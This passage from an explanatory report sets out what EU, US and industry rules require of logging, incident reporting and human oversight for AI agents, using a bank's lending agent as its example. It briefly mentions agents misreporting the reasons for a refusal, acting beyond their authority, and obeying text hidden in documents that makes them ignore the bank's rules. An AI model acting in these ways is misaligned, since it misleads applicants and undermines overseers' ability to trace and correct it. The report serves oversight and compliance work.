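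OpenAI already knew during the next 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform those affected even with partial information. Whatever the legal deadline, the bank could do the same by sending a first notice that separates what it knows from what it is still checking.

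OpenAI then sent the message to the wrong inbox, one for security tips from the public that staff checked once a day. Nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after it arrived. An alert at the bank could also sit unread in a shared mailbox. Each alert needs a named recipient, a deadline for opening it and a second person who receives it if the deadline passes.

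AWS recommends testing containment every quarter, and the bank could test this route at the same time. The bank would plant a harmless faulty session without telling the reviewers, then measure how long the session takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the agent.

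## What EU law requires of agent logs

The EU's AI Act limits the bank's freedom to decide what to record, how long to keep it and whom to tell about a fault. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main logging duties in July 2026 but did not reword them. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, as of September 2026) has the original text of the logging article with the new dates.

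### Which agents are high-risk

The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act has no separate category for agents and classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. An agent can be high-risk in two ways:

- Annex I products. The agent is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts.
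- Annex III uses. The agent does one of the jobs listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing whether a person is creditworthy.

The lending agent falls under Annex III. An agent that assesses only companies would not, but the five business partners' application is covered because the agent scores each partner's personal credit report. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do minor work, and an agent that only checks whether a form is complete might qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, so it doesn't apply to the lending agent. This is true even if a separate model behind `score_applicant` calculates the score, because the agent still uses the score to decide.

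A company's duties also depend on its role. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the definitions. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The bank is both if it built the lending agent for its own use, but if it bought the agent ready-made, the vendor is the provider.

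A bank that uses a general-purpose assistant to assess borrowers becomes the provider of the resulting high-risk system. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor must then give the bank technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, so the bank should read the terms before building.

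### When the duties start

The duties on recording, retention, access and use by deployers start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, instead of in August 2026 and August 2027. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, which formally started to apply on 2 August 2026. But these articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems don't apply yet, so the two articles probably have no practical effect on the lending agent before December 2027.

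If a system such as the lending agent enters service before 2 December 2027, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. An agent's design can change every month, and it is unclear whether a new model, rewritten instructions or a fifth tool would count as significant. A bank that relied on this rule would need a dated record of every change to show that none was significant.

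### Automatic recording

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists three purposes that the log has to support:

1. Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it. For the lending agent, the order of the tool calls would reveal a decision sent before scoring, and the model version would reveal a change of model.
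2. Helping the provider monitor the system after release. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests drift detection on the logged data as one way to do this.
3. Letting the deployer monitor the system in use. The bank's staff need enough data to notice, for instance, that refusals have doubled since last week.

The first sentence of Article 12 concerns what a system is able to record. OpenTelemetry's default settings, for example, don't record which application a decision concerned. A provider could argue that the system still "allows" fuller logging because the customer can switch it on. This may satisfy the first sentence, but a log without application numbers is of little use for the third purpose. Providers would be safer shipping the system with those fields switched on.

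### Keeping the logs and watching the agent

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (full text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, as datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains.

Six months of lending amounts to about 1.8 million sessions, or roughly 330 gigabytes at the earlier estimate of 1.8 gigabytes a day. Storing that much is not an obstacle, but default retention settings might be. The 30 to 90 days that AWS suggests for operational logs is too short if the bank keeps no other logs. Six months may also be too short for lending, because a loan runs for years and a refused applicant may complain long after the decision.

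Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a vendor hosts the agent and its traces, the bank may control very few logs and have no duty to keep the rest, but it would then have nothing to show an applicant who complains. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its model and tool suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. A bank that builds its own agent could use this agreement to require suppliers to report the exact model version for every call and to secure a right to export the logs.

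Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use. The bank can therefore weigh the harm an agent might do against the cost of stopping it only until it has reason to suspect such a risk. After that, it must suspend the agent even if that is expensive.

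### Access for authorities

Article 21 requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the automatically generated logs if the authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate under Article 26. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can also request information created or maintained under the Act. Since the Omnibus, these bodies make their requests through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and are entitled to a machine-readable format. A bank that can produce only dashboard screenshots might have trouble answering such a request.

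The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers that built both an agent and its underlying general-purpose model, such as an AI laboratory that sells its own lending agent. The Office can order a company to retain all data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance, so a company that deletes data on a fixed schedule needs a way to suspend deletion. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that ignores a formal order to supply information. It does not supervise financial institutions' own lending systems.

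### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data about the system's performance for as long as the system is in use, and to use these data to check whether the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems. For the lending agent, this would include its interactions with the agent that checks documents.

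The provider has to write a monitoring plan. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the plan. Instead, the Commission must issue guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties start. A company that waited for the guidance would have little time to collect baseline data.

The article doesn't specify anomaly detection or any other method. A provider of a small system might manage by having staff read monthly samples. With 10,000 sessions a day, the bank would probably need some statistics to analyse performance systematically. It would have to compare outcomes, such as refusal rates for similar applicants, as well as tool calls and token counts, because an agent can discriminate while making its usual 8 calls.

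### Serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

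| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach that harms people in several member states. The 15-day deadline would apply to a lending agent that discriminates in one country, but the deadline might be two days if the same agent ran in four.

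For lenders, the third result on the list matters most. An agent that refuses people because of their ethnic origin would clearly qualify. The refusal caused by a namesake's default might also count, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be accurate, and the Act sets no threshold of seriousness for this result. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* concludes from the examples in the draft guidance that the Commission intends a broad scope. The bank's lending reviewers therefore need a way to pass any confirmed fault to the legal department, even one that looks small.

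Article 73 doesn't specify whether a company "becomes aware" when the detector raises an alert or when a person confirms it. This matters little if a reviewer opens the alert within an hour, but an alert could sit in a shared mailbox for two weeks. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it, which would be nearly twice Article 73's general limit. A provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later, so an unfinished investigation doesn't justify missing the deadline.

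The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. It can hold back letters before then because this leaves the agent intact, but rewriting the agent's instructions to test a theory would alter it. AWS's advice to take a snapshot before containment fits this rule well.

A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a provider that doesn't answer within 24 hours counts as unreachable.

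### The rule for financial institutions

Banks already have extensive duties under EU financial law, and the AI Act lets them meet several of its own duties that way.

- Logs become part of the documentation that the bank keeps under financial services law, which often sets longer periods than six months.
- The duty to monitor as a deployer counts as fulfilled if the bank follows the internal governance rules in that law. SpringLex, a website that reproduces EU legislation, has the wording.
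- Where EU law already requires equivalent incident reports, the bank reports only fundamental-rights incidents under Article 73. The EU's rules on IT incidents in finance probably count as equivalent.

None of this exempts the agent from automatic recording under Article 12. The exception for monitoring is also narrow. It refers to "the monitoring obligation", while the same paragraph contains separate duties to suspend a risky system and to report serious incidents. The bank should assume those duties still apply.

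### Fines

The maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which papers on agent logging sometimes cite, is for prohibited practices such as social scoring. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fines, and the last column applies them to a bank with a turnover of €2 billion.

| Infringement | Ceiling | For this bank |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
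| Most duties of providers and deployers, including logging | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
| Misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |

The ceiling is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. For the second and third rows, the Omnibus extended the lower ceiling to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies.

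The 3% ceiling applies directly to breaches of Article 26, and to breaches of Articles 12 and 19 through Article 16, which sets out providers' general duties. Articles 72 and 73 are not on the list of infringements with this ceiling, so national law sets the penalty for breaching them. However, Article 17, which is on the list, requires providers to have procedures for both monitoring and incident reports.

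The third row matters for log exports because it also covers incorrect and incomplete answers. If the bank gives its supervisor a 10% sample of sessions and describes it as the full record, it could be fined for that answer even if the agent did nothing wrong.

### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act specifies no fields for a lending agent. It also prescribes no log format, sampling rate or protection against tampering.

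A company could therefore comply with Article 12 using an ordinary database that its administrators can edit. Signed records would be stronger evidence, but Kainan and Hershman point out that the signed envelope in their design doesn't prevent deletion.

The word "anomalies" appears in Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight. The article requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to monitor it to detect and address anomalies. It gives this task to people and leaves open whether they use software to help.

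Technical standards are supposed to fill these gaps. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards on record-keeping, among other topics, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Two drafts concern logs. ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, comes from the international standards bodies and became a Draft International Standard in 2025. It covers logging capabilities, requirements and an information model (a common description of what an event record contains), and companies are meant to use it with a risk management system. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

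Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal. Until then, a vendor's claim that its logs follow ISO/IEC 24970 describes their structure but doesn't establish compliance with Article 12. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guidance, the *Records guide*. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and the Omnibus extended the scope of those guidelines to the deployer's duties in Article 26.

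### Limits from data protection law

The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act, and a lending log is full of personal data. The GDPR requires a company to collect no more than it needs (minimisation) and to delete data it no longer needs (storage limitation). The AI Act's minimum justifies keeping the required logs for six months, but not keeping everything. A complete prompt might contain three months of bank statements, with payments to a clinic or a trade union that reveal sensitive facts. The short decision records suggested earlier are easier to justify, especially if the separate document store has its own deletion date.

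An applicant can ask the bank to erase her data, but the GDPR lets the bank refuse if the law requires it to keep the data. This exception would cover the Article 12 log but not an engineer's debugging copy. The AI Act imposes no retention duty on the lending agent before 2 December 2027, so until then the bank needs another reason to refuse, usually financial law or a pending legal claim. If the bank must erase something from a protected log, it can redact the entry or delete the key that decrypts it.

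Applicants can also ask for a copy of their data. In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer of a Finnish bank was entitled to learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but normally not which employees had done so. The same reasoning probably covers an agent's calls to `read_application`. The bank should therefore be able to search its log by applicant and leave the loan officer's name out of its reply.

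Testing for discrimination may require data on ethnicity or health. The Omnibus allows deployers as well as providers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. This seems to rule out sending the data to a monitoring tool hosted by an outside vendor, so the bank would have to run the test on its own systems.

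Agent logs also record what employees do. The lending log shows which cases each loan officer opened, how often she overrode the agent and how long she took to read an alert. The AI Act lets member states keep rules that protect workers more strongly, and in Germany a works council has a right to take part in the decision before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. Annex III also lists AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. The bank can probably group alerts by loan officer to find faults in the agent, but if it uses an AI-based detector to rate the officers, the detector itself could become a high-risk system with its own logging duties.

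### Whether a compliant log is enough for human oversight

A log can arguably satisfy Article 12 and still be of little use to the people who oversee the agent under Article 14, who must be able to interpret and override the system's output and stop the system. If the bank's log contains the time of each session, the tool calls in order, the application number, the model version and the decision, the bank could use it to spot a decision sent too early, look for drift and track the refusal rate. Those uses cover the three purposes in Article 12. But a reviewer deciding whether to overturn a refusal would learn almost nothing from the log. She couldn't discover that the credit report belonged to someone else with the same name, because the log contains neither the report nor the birth date on it.

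Zhu and Pu's experiment gives this argument some support because models that read only the basic OpenTelemetry fields could detect faults but almost never find where they began. It doesn't show how well a loan officer with access to the bank's other files would do.

Such a thin log might not satisfy Article 12, which requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A supervisor could plausibly decide that, for lending, this includes the evidence behind each decision. But the duty doesn't apply yet, so no one can rely on that reading.

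Article 12 was not meant to guarantee oversight alone, since the provider must also meet Articles 13 and 14. Article 13 requires instructions that help deployers collect, store and interpret the logs where relevant. A bank could keep a brief log and give its reviewers a separate screen with the credit report, the application and a button to hold the letter before it is sent. This might serve oversight better than a full log, which a reviewer usually opens after the letter has gone. The log would also contain less personal data.

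That reading of the law seems right, but the screen helps only while the case is open. EdLaw notes that people affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can obtain an explanation of that decision. If an applicant asks four months later, the bank has to reconstruct what the reviewer had in front of her, which requires the documents or a reliable reference to them.

The bank can test its log before an applicant or an auditor does. It could give a reviewer 50 old refusals, a few with planted errors such as a credit report for another person with the same name, and let her use only the stored records. The share of planted errors she finds would be better evidence than an Article 12 checklist that the records support oversight.

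## Log requirements in finance, health care, payments and general standards

Under the AI Act, companies can choose most of their log fields, the log format and how they protect logs against tampering. Older rules for particular industries are stricter on some of these points. Most of these rules don't mention agents, but they apply when an agent handles something they already cover, such as a customer's order, a patient's file or a card number.

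The US rules on securities, credit and health data are law. The payment card industry enforces its standard by contract. SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and the new frameworks for agents are voluntary, although a large customer may refuse to buy from a company that doesn't follow them.

### Securities firms and Rule 17a-4

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets how long broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep their records and in what form. Rule 17a-3 lists most of the records they must create. Agent traces aren't on the list, but an agent's output is a required record if it is one of the listed kinds, such as an order ticket, or a message about the firm's business.

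Firms must keep order tickets and business messages for three years, and ledgers and daily trading records for six. They must promptly supply copies if the SEC, state regulators or FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, request them.

For many years, electronic records had to be in "write once, read many" (WORM) storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase. FINRA (2022) sets out the alternative that the SEC added, which is a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The SEC dates the change to 3 January 2023, with compliance required from 3 May. Under the rule, the audit trail must contain:

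- every modification and deletion of a record or any part of it;
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record;
- the identity of the individual who did it, if applicable;
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original.

Suppose a brokerage's agent tells a customer that an order went through at $52 a share, and someone later tries to change the stored message to $50. WORM storage prevents the change, while a system that uses the audit trail can allow it but must record it and be able to restore the original. The SEC explains that the audit trail therefore lets many firms use the systems they already run for business purposes.

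If an agent makes the change, a firm might argue that there is no "individual" to identify. Recording both the agent and the person whose authority it used would be safer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that every consequential action should be traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. It finds few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

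The audit trail in Rule 17a-4 is a history of changes to a record, and it doesn't explain why an agent sent a message. A brokerage could comply with the rule and still be unable to say which tool supplied a price in that message. The rule requires the storage system to verify automatically that it stores records completely and accurately, but it doesn't require anyone to look for unusual behaviour in them.

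The SEC may soon narrow these duties. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that two recordkeeping proposals were on the agency's agenda for October. One would clarify or remove the test of whether a message relates to the firm's "business as such". This matters for agents because they can exchange thousands of messages while preparing one order, and it is unclear which of these pass the test. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, wants the rules to cover fewer communications and set a uniform retention period of three years.

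### FINRA and the bank supervisors on agents

FINRA published observations on AI agents on 27 January 2026, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA warns that agents may act beyond their authority and that their multi-step behaviour can be difficult to trace, explain or reconstruct, according to a summary on Mondaq. However, FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) states that the observations create no new legal requirements.

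Existing requirements still apply. FINRA's *GenAI* cites the rules on communications and recordkeeping, as well as Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. Firms must keep required FINRA records for six years under Rule 4511 if no other rule sets a period. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that FINRA has also urged firms to log prompts and outputs. This is advice, but a firm that can't reconstruct what its agent did would have trouble showing that it supervised the agent.

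*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) calls a checkpoint on tool calls a "FINRA-mandated guardrail", but FINRA's own disclaimer doesn't support the word "mandated". FINRA may issue stricter guidance later, since its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* invites firms to describe their experience with agents to inform that guidance.

US bank supervisors offer even less guidance on agents. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies revised their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026. Guda and colleagues report that the agencies left out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to rely on their general risk management.

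The Financial Stability Board, an international body whose recommendations aren't legally binding, finalized 12 practices for financial firms in October. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), firms should document how they use AI, monitor it in proportion to the risk, and define when an agent needs human approval. For example, the lending bank could require approval to refuse any loan of more than 20,000 euros. An auditor would expect the log to contain an approval for each such refusal. The Board also dropped a draft recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", because agents reason differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways.

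### Giving reasons for a refused loan

If the bank starts lending to consumers in the United States, its agent's refusals fall under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and applies to creditors whatever software they use. A creditor must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or didn't reach the passing score isn't enough.

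The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must describe the factors the creditor "actually considered or scored". It also describes acceptable ways to select them. In one, the creditor compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose `score_applicant` has a pass mark of 168 and refuses an applicant with 125 points:

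| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 20 | 55 | −35 |
| Debt compared with income | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Time in current job | 35 | 30 | +5 |
| Total | 125 | 170 | −45 |

The principal reasons are the missed payments and the amount of debt. But the agent writes the letter, and three things can go wrong between the score and the letter.

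The agent may give a plausible reason that isn't the real one. If it wrongly cites a short time in the job, the notice violates Regulation B even though the refusal was justified. The bank can prevent this by having ordinary code select the reasons from the score and using the agent only to word them.

The agent may also add its own judgement. Suppose another applicant passes with 175 points, but the agent refuses the application because of something it read in a bank statement. The reasons given for the refusal must then come from that judgement. The only record of it may be the agent's explanation, which is weak evidence of what caused the decision. Compliance would be easier if the agent could refuse only on the score or under a written rule.

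Finally, the score may rest on wrong data. If the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, the bank can cite them in its letter and still meet Regulation B's duty to give accurate reasons, because it did consider them, even though the refusal was a mistake. The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps by also requiring the bank to name the credit bureau and tell the applicant about the right to dispute the report.

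In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned creditors that use AI not to pick reasons for these notices from its sample form unless they were the actual reasons. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025. Guda and colleagues report that amendments to Regulation B, in force since 21 July 2026, left the underlying requirement to give accurate reasons unchanged. The amendments did remove the effects test, which had allowed discrimination claims based on unequal outcomes without proof of intent. State laws may still allow such claims.

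A creditor must keep a consumer credit application, the recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice and the reasons for 25 months after the notice, or generally 12 months for business credit. If an agent read three months of bank statements before refusing an application, those statements are part of the information used. A 10% sample of traces is therefore not enough unless the bank keeps this material elsewhere. Regulators can examine the records, and an applicant can sue for up to five years after a violation, so a bank that deletes everything at 25 months may have no evidence to defend itself against a later lawsuit.

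Regulation B doesn't require the company to protect its logs from tampering or to review them. But unlike most of these rules, it requires the company to explain a decision, and the company can't do that with only a list of who opened which file.

### What one lender had to add

Guda and colleagues describe an agent system that a consumer lender used to verify applicants' identities. A main agent directed four others that checked documents, fetched credit bureau data and looked up policies. Guda and colleagues report that, without extra software, no agent framework produced a record of each decision that could support a refusal notice.

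The tool call logs didn't contain the lender's case number, so an auditor who started from a refusal couldn't reliably find the documents and policy checks behind it. The team fixed this by requiring every tool call to include the case number, which meant modifying and retesting every existing tool. Internal auditors could then reconstruct the chain of calls for any case.

The lender also recorded the version of each policy that the agent retrieved, but this didn't guarantee that the version was current. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the new text was waiting for approval, so the agent kept applying the old one. An internal audit found the problem, which the monitoring tools had missed. A baseline wouldn't have revealed it either, for the same reason as with the consent violation.

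The paper goes further and proposes a check before each decision becomes final:

1. Fetch every event recorded under the case number.
2. Look for gaps in the events' sequence numbers.
3. Confirm that the record contains an approved policy, the tool calls and the decision, and that personal data was removed before each model call.
4. If anything is missing or invalid, send the case to a person.

Guda and colleagues prove that a case passes this check exactly when it satisfies their five conditions. The proof assumes that every tool call and model call goes through the recording software, that the log is tamper-evident and that the policy store correctly lists the policies in force. The last assumption fails for the outdated identity rule, so those cases could have passed. A record can also be complete and accurate when the decision it documents was wrong.

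An additional check compares the recorded reasons with those the policy should produce. It would flag a refusal if text hidden in a document had caused the agent to ignore the bank's rules, but it would miss a manipulated income figure that led to a refusal the policy allows.

The finding that no framework was sufficient comes from one deployment, and the paper doesn't name the frameworks the team tried or give their number. The lender's audit records are confidential. The paper's account of the policy failure is also inconsistent, because the approval step appears both as the cause of the delay and as the remedy introduced afterwards. The main finding is still plausible because OpenTelemetry's default tool span, for example, would contain neither the applicant's points nor the credit report.

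### Health records

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to health plans, most health care providers and the "business associates" that handle patient data for them. A monitoring vendor that stores traces containing patients' symptoms or appointments is normally a business associate and needs a business associate contract.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic patient data. It also requires regular review of records such as audit logs and access reports, but doesn't specify which fields to log or how often to review them. The Department of Health and Human Services can demand records when it investigates. In January 2025 it proposed a much more detailed Security Rule, so companies should check for a final version before designing a system around the existing text.

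For a hospital's scheduling agent, the log should at least show which patient files the agent opened, when, and for which user. If the traces contain prompts with medical details, the trace store holds patient data, so the hospital also has to record and review who reads the traces.

Compliance advisers disagree about how long the HIPAA Security Rule requires companies to keep audit logs. The rule sets a six-year retention period for "documentation", which covers written policies and any action, activity or assessment that the rule requires a company to document. Some advisers count audit logs as documentation because the rule requires companies to record system activity, so they conclude that the logs must be kept for six years. Others consider recording system activity separate from documenting compliance and conclude that the rule sets no retention period for raw logs.

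The narrow reading seems closer to the text, but it doesn't allow a hospital to delete all its logs after a few months. The rule expressly requires documentation of security incidents and their outcomes, so log entries in an incident file must be kept for six years. Patients can also ask for an account of certain disclosures over the previous six years, except most of those made for treatment, payment and ordinary operations.

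A hospital could keep a short access record for six years and delete full prompts much sooner. At 10,000 sessions a day and the earlier estimate of 2 kilobytes per record, six years of access records would take up about 44 gigabytes, while full traces at 180 kilobytes each would take up nearly 4 terabytes. Storing either amount is affordable, so the better reason to delete the prompts is to limit the harm from a leak.

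### Payment cards

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data, or that can affect its security. Card companies and banks enforce it through their contracts with merchants and service providers. An agent that works on disputed card payments would handle card numbers, unlike the lending agent.

Requirement 10 of PCI DSS is the most detailed logging rule in this section. Under version 4.0.1, logs must record events that include individual users' access to card data, all actions taken with administrative access, failed access attempts, changes to credentials, access to the logs themselves, and any stopping or pausing of the logs. Each entry must contain the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether the event succeeded, its origin, and the data or system affected.

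With a shared account, the user field wouldn't identify the agent. Giving each agent its own account would fix that, but the bank would still need to link the action to the employee who started the session.

The standard also regulates what happens to the entries:

- The company limits who can read the logs, protects them from modification and promptly backs them up.
- Software has to raise an alert if someone changes existing log data.
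- The company reviews security events and the logs of systems with card data at least once a day. This review has had to be automated since 31 March 2025.
- Staff have to address the exceptions and anomalies that the review finds.
- The logs last at least 12 months, and the latest three months must be available for immediate analysis.

An assessor may ask for the logs and for evidence of the daily reviews, and investigators will want both after a breach.

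Daily review of failed access attempts could have shortened the Medicare incident, though PCI DSS didn't govern that website. The standard offers much less protection against wrong decisions, because every log entry can look normal when an agent with valid access refunds the wrong customer.

### Voluntary standards and frameworks

SOC 2 is an audit report on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Companies commission one to show customers that their security works. One criterion requires the company to monitor its systems for anomalies that could indicate malicious acts, natural disasters or errors, and to analyse whether they are security events. The criteria don't prescribe a detection method, a log format or a retention period.

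In a Type 2 audit, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period, often 6 to 12 months, so the organization must keep its evidence at least until the audit ends. If the bank raised 13 alerts a day, the auditor might pick 25 of the year's 4,700 or so and ask how each one ended. The alert record described earlier would contain the answers.

Guda and colleagues also found, during a review of their lender's access rights, that the agents used service accounts with far more permissions than their tasks needed. Nobody could justify these permissions by a job role. No agent had misused them, but the excess access was itself an audit finding.

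ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and outside auditors can certify compliance. One control requires the company to decide at which stages of an AI system's life it records event logs, which must include at least the stage when the system is in use. Another covers monitoring during operation. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission, so readers can't tell from a certificate alone which fields an agent records or how long the company keeps them.

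OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is a list of requirements that a tester can check one by one. It covers logging and the detection of abnormal behaviour separately, which is useful when a company evaluates a monitoring product, because a tool may store every prompt and still fail to detect an attack.

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a general catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Federal agencies must apply it to most of their systems, and other organisations can adopt it voluntarily. Its logging controls require each entry to record what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and the people or other entities involved. The word "entities" fits agents better than PCI DSS's "individual users". Organisations choose how long to keep logs and how often to review them for unusual activity. The controls also require them to protect logs from unauthorised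 change and deletion, and to alert someone if they detect either.

The frameworks written for agents are newer and less exact. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) survey several of them in a companion report to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*. Singapore's framework for agentic AI recommends giving agents their own identities to track what each one does and who is accountable for it. The AI safety framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls for operational logs of system and user activity. This framework is guidance, although the report describes it as "mandating" logs. The binding rule is in China's Cybersecurity Law, which requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

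### The requirements compared

The table leaves out the Singapore, TC260 and OWASP documents, which set no fixed retention period.

| Regime | Binding on | What to record | Minimum period | Protection from changes | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers, by law | Listed business records | 3 or 6 years for most | WORM storage or a trail of all changes | None |
| FINRA Rules 3110 and 4511 | FINRA's members | Required books and records | 6 years if no other rule sets one | As in Rule 17a-4 | Reasonable supervision |
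| Regulation B | Creditors, by law | Application, information used, notice and reasons | 25 months for consumer credit | None | None |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Health care organisations and their vendors, by law | Activity in systems with patient data | 6 years for documentation, disputed for raw logs | None specific to logs | Regular |
| PCI DSS | Organisations handling card data, by contract | Listed events and fields | 12 months | Access limits, backups and change alerts | Daily and automated |
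| SOC 2 | Voluntary | Evidence that controls worked | None | Company decides | Monitoring for anomalies |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Events while the system is in use | None | Company decides | Monitoring in operation |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Federal agencies, voluntary for others | Event, time, place, source, outcome and identity | Organisation decides | Protection and alerts | At a chosen frequency |
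| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators, by law | Network operation and security events | 6 months | General duty to prevent tampering | Monitoring of the network |

Regulation B and Rule 17a-4 require companies to keep records but not to review them. HIPAA, PCI DSS and the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule do require a review. The Safeguards Rule applies to many lenders that aren't banks, and requires them to log what authorised users do and detect unauthorised use of customer data. FINRA's supervision rule is broader because it concerns whether the firm's business complies with the law, but it lets the firm choose the method.

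None of these regimes requires a statistical baseline, a particular recall or a maximum false alarm rate. A bank could pass a PCI DSS assessment with simple rules if they covered the listed events and staff followed up the alerts. Without that follow-up, it could fail even if it ran an isolation forest every hour. Compliance is therefore a weak reason to buy a particular anomaly detector.

### Whether regulators are converging

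Bengio and colleagues claim that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, so companies are likely to repeat the claim. The report supports it with four texts:

- The OECD's AI Principles call for traceability that allows people to analyse an AI system's outcomes.
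- The TC260 framework calls for operational logs.
- China's computer emergency response centre recommends a "complete operational log audit mechanism" for the open-source agent OpenClaw.
- The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging.

The AI Act is the only quoted text that is binding law, and the only one whose quoted wording requires automatic recording. Its logging duties don't start until December 2027. None of the quoted passages mentions tamper-evidence.

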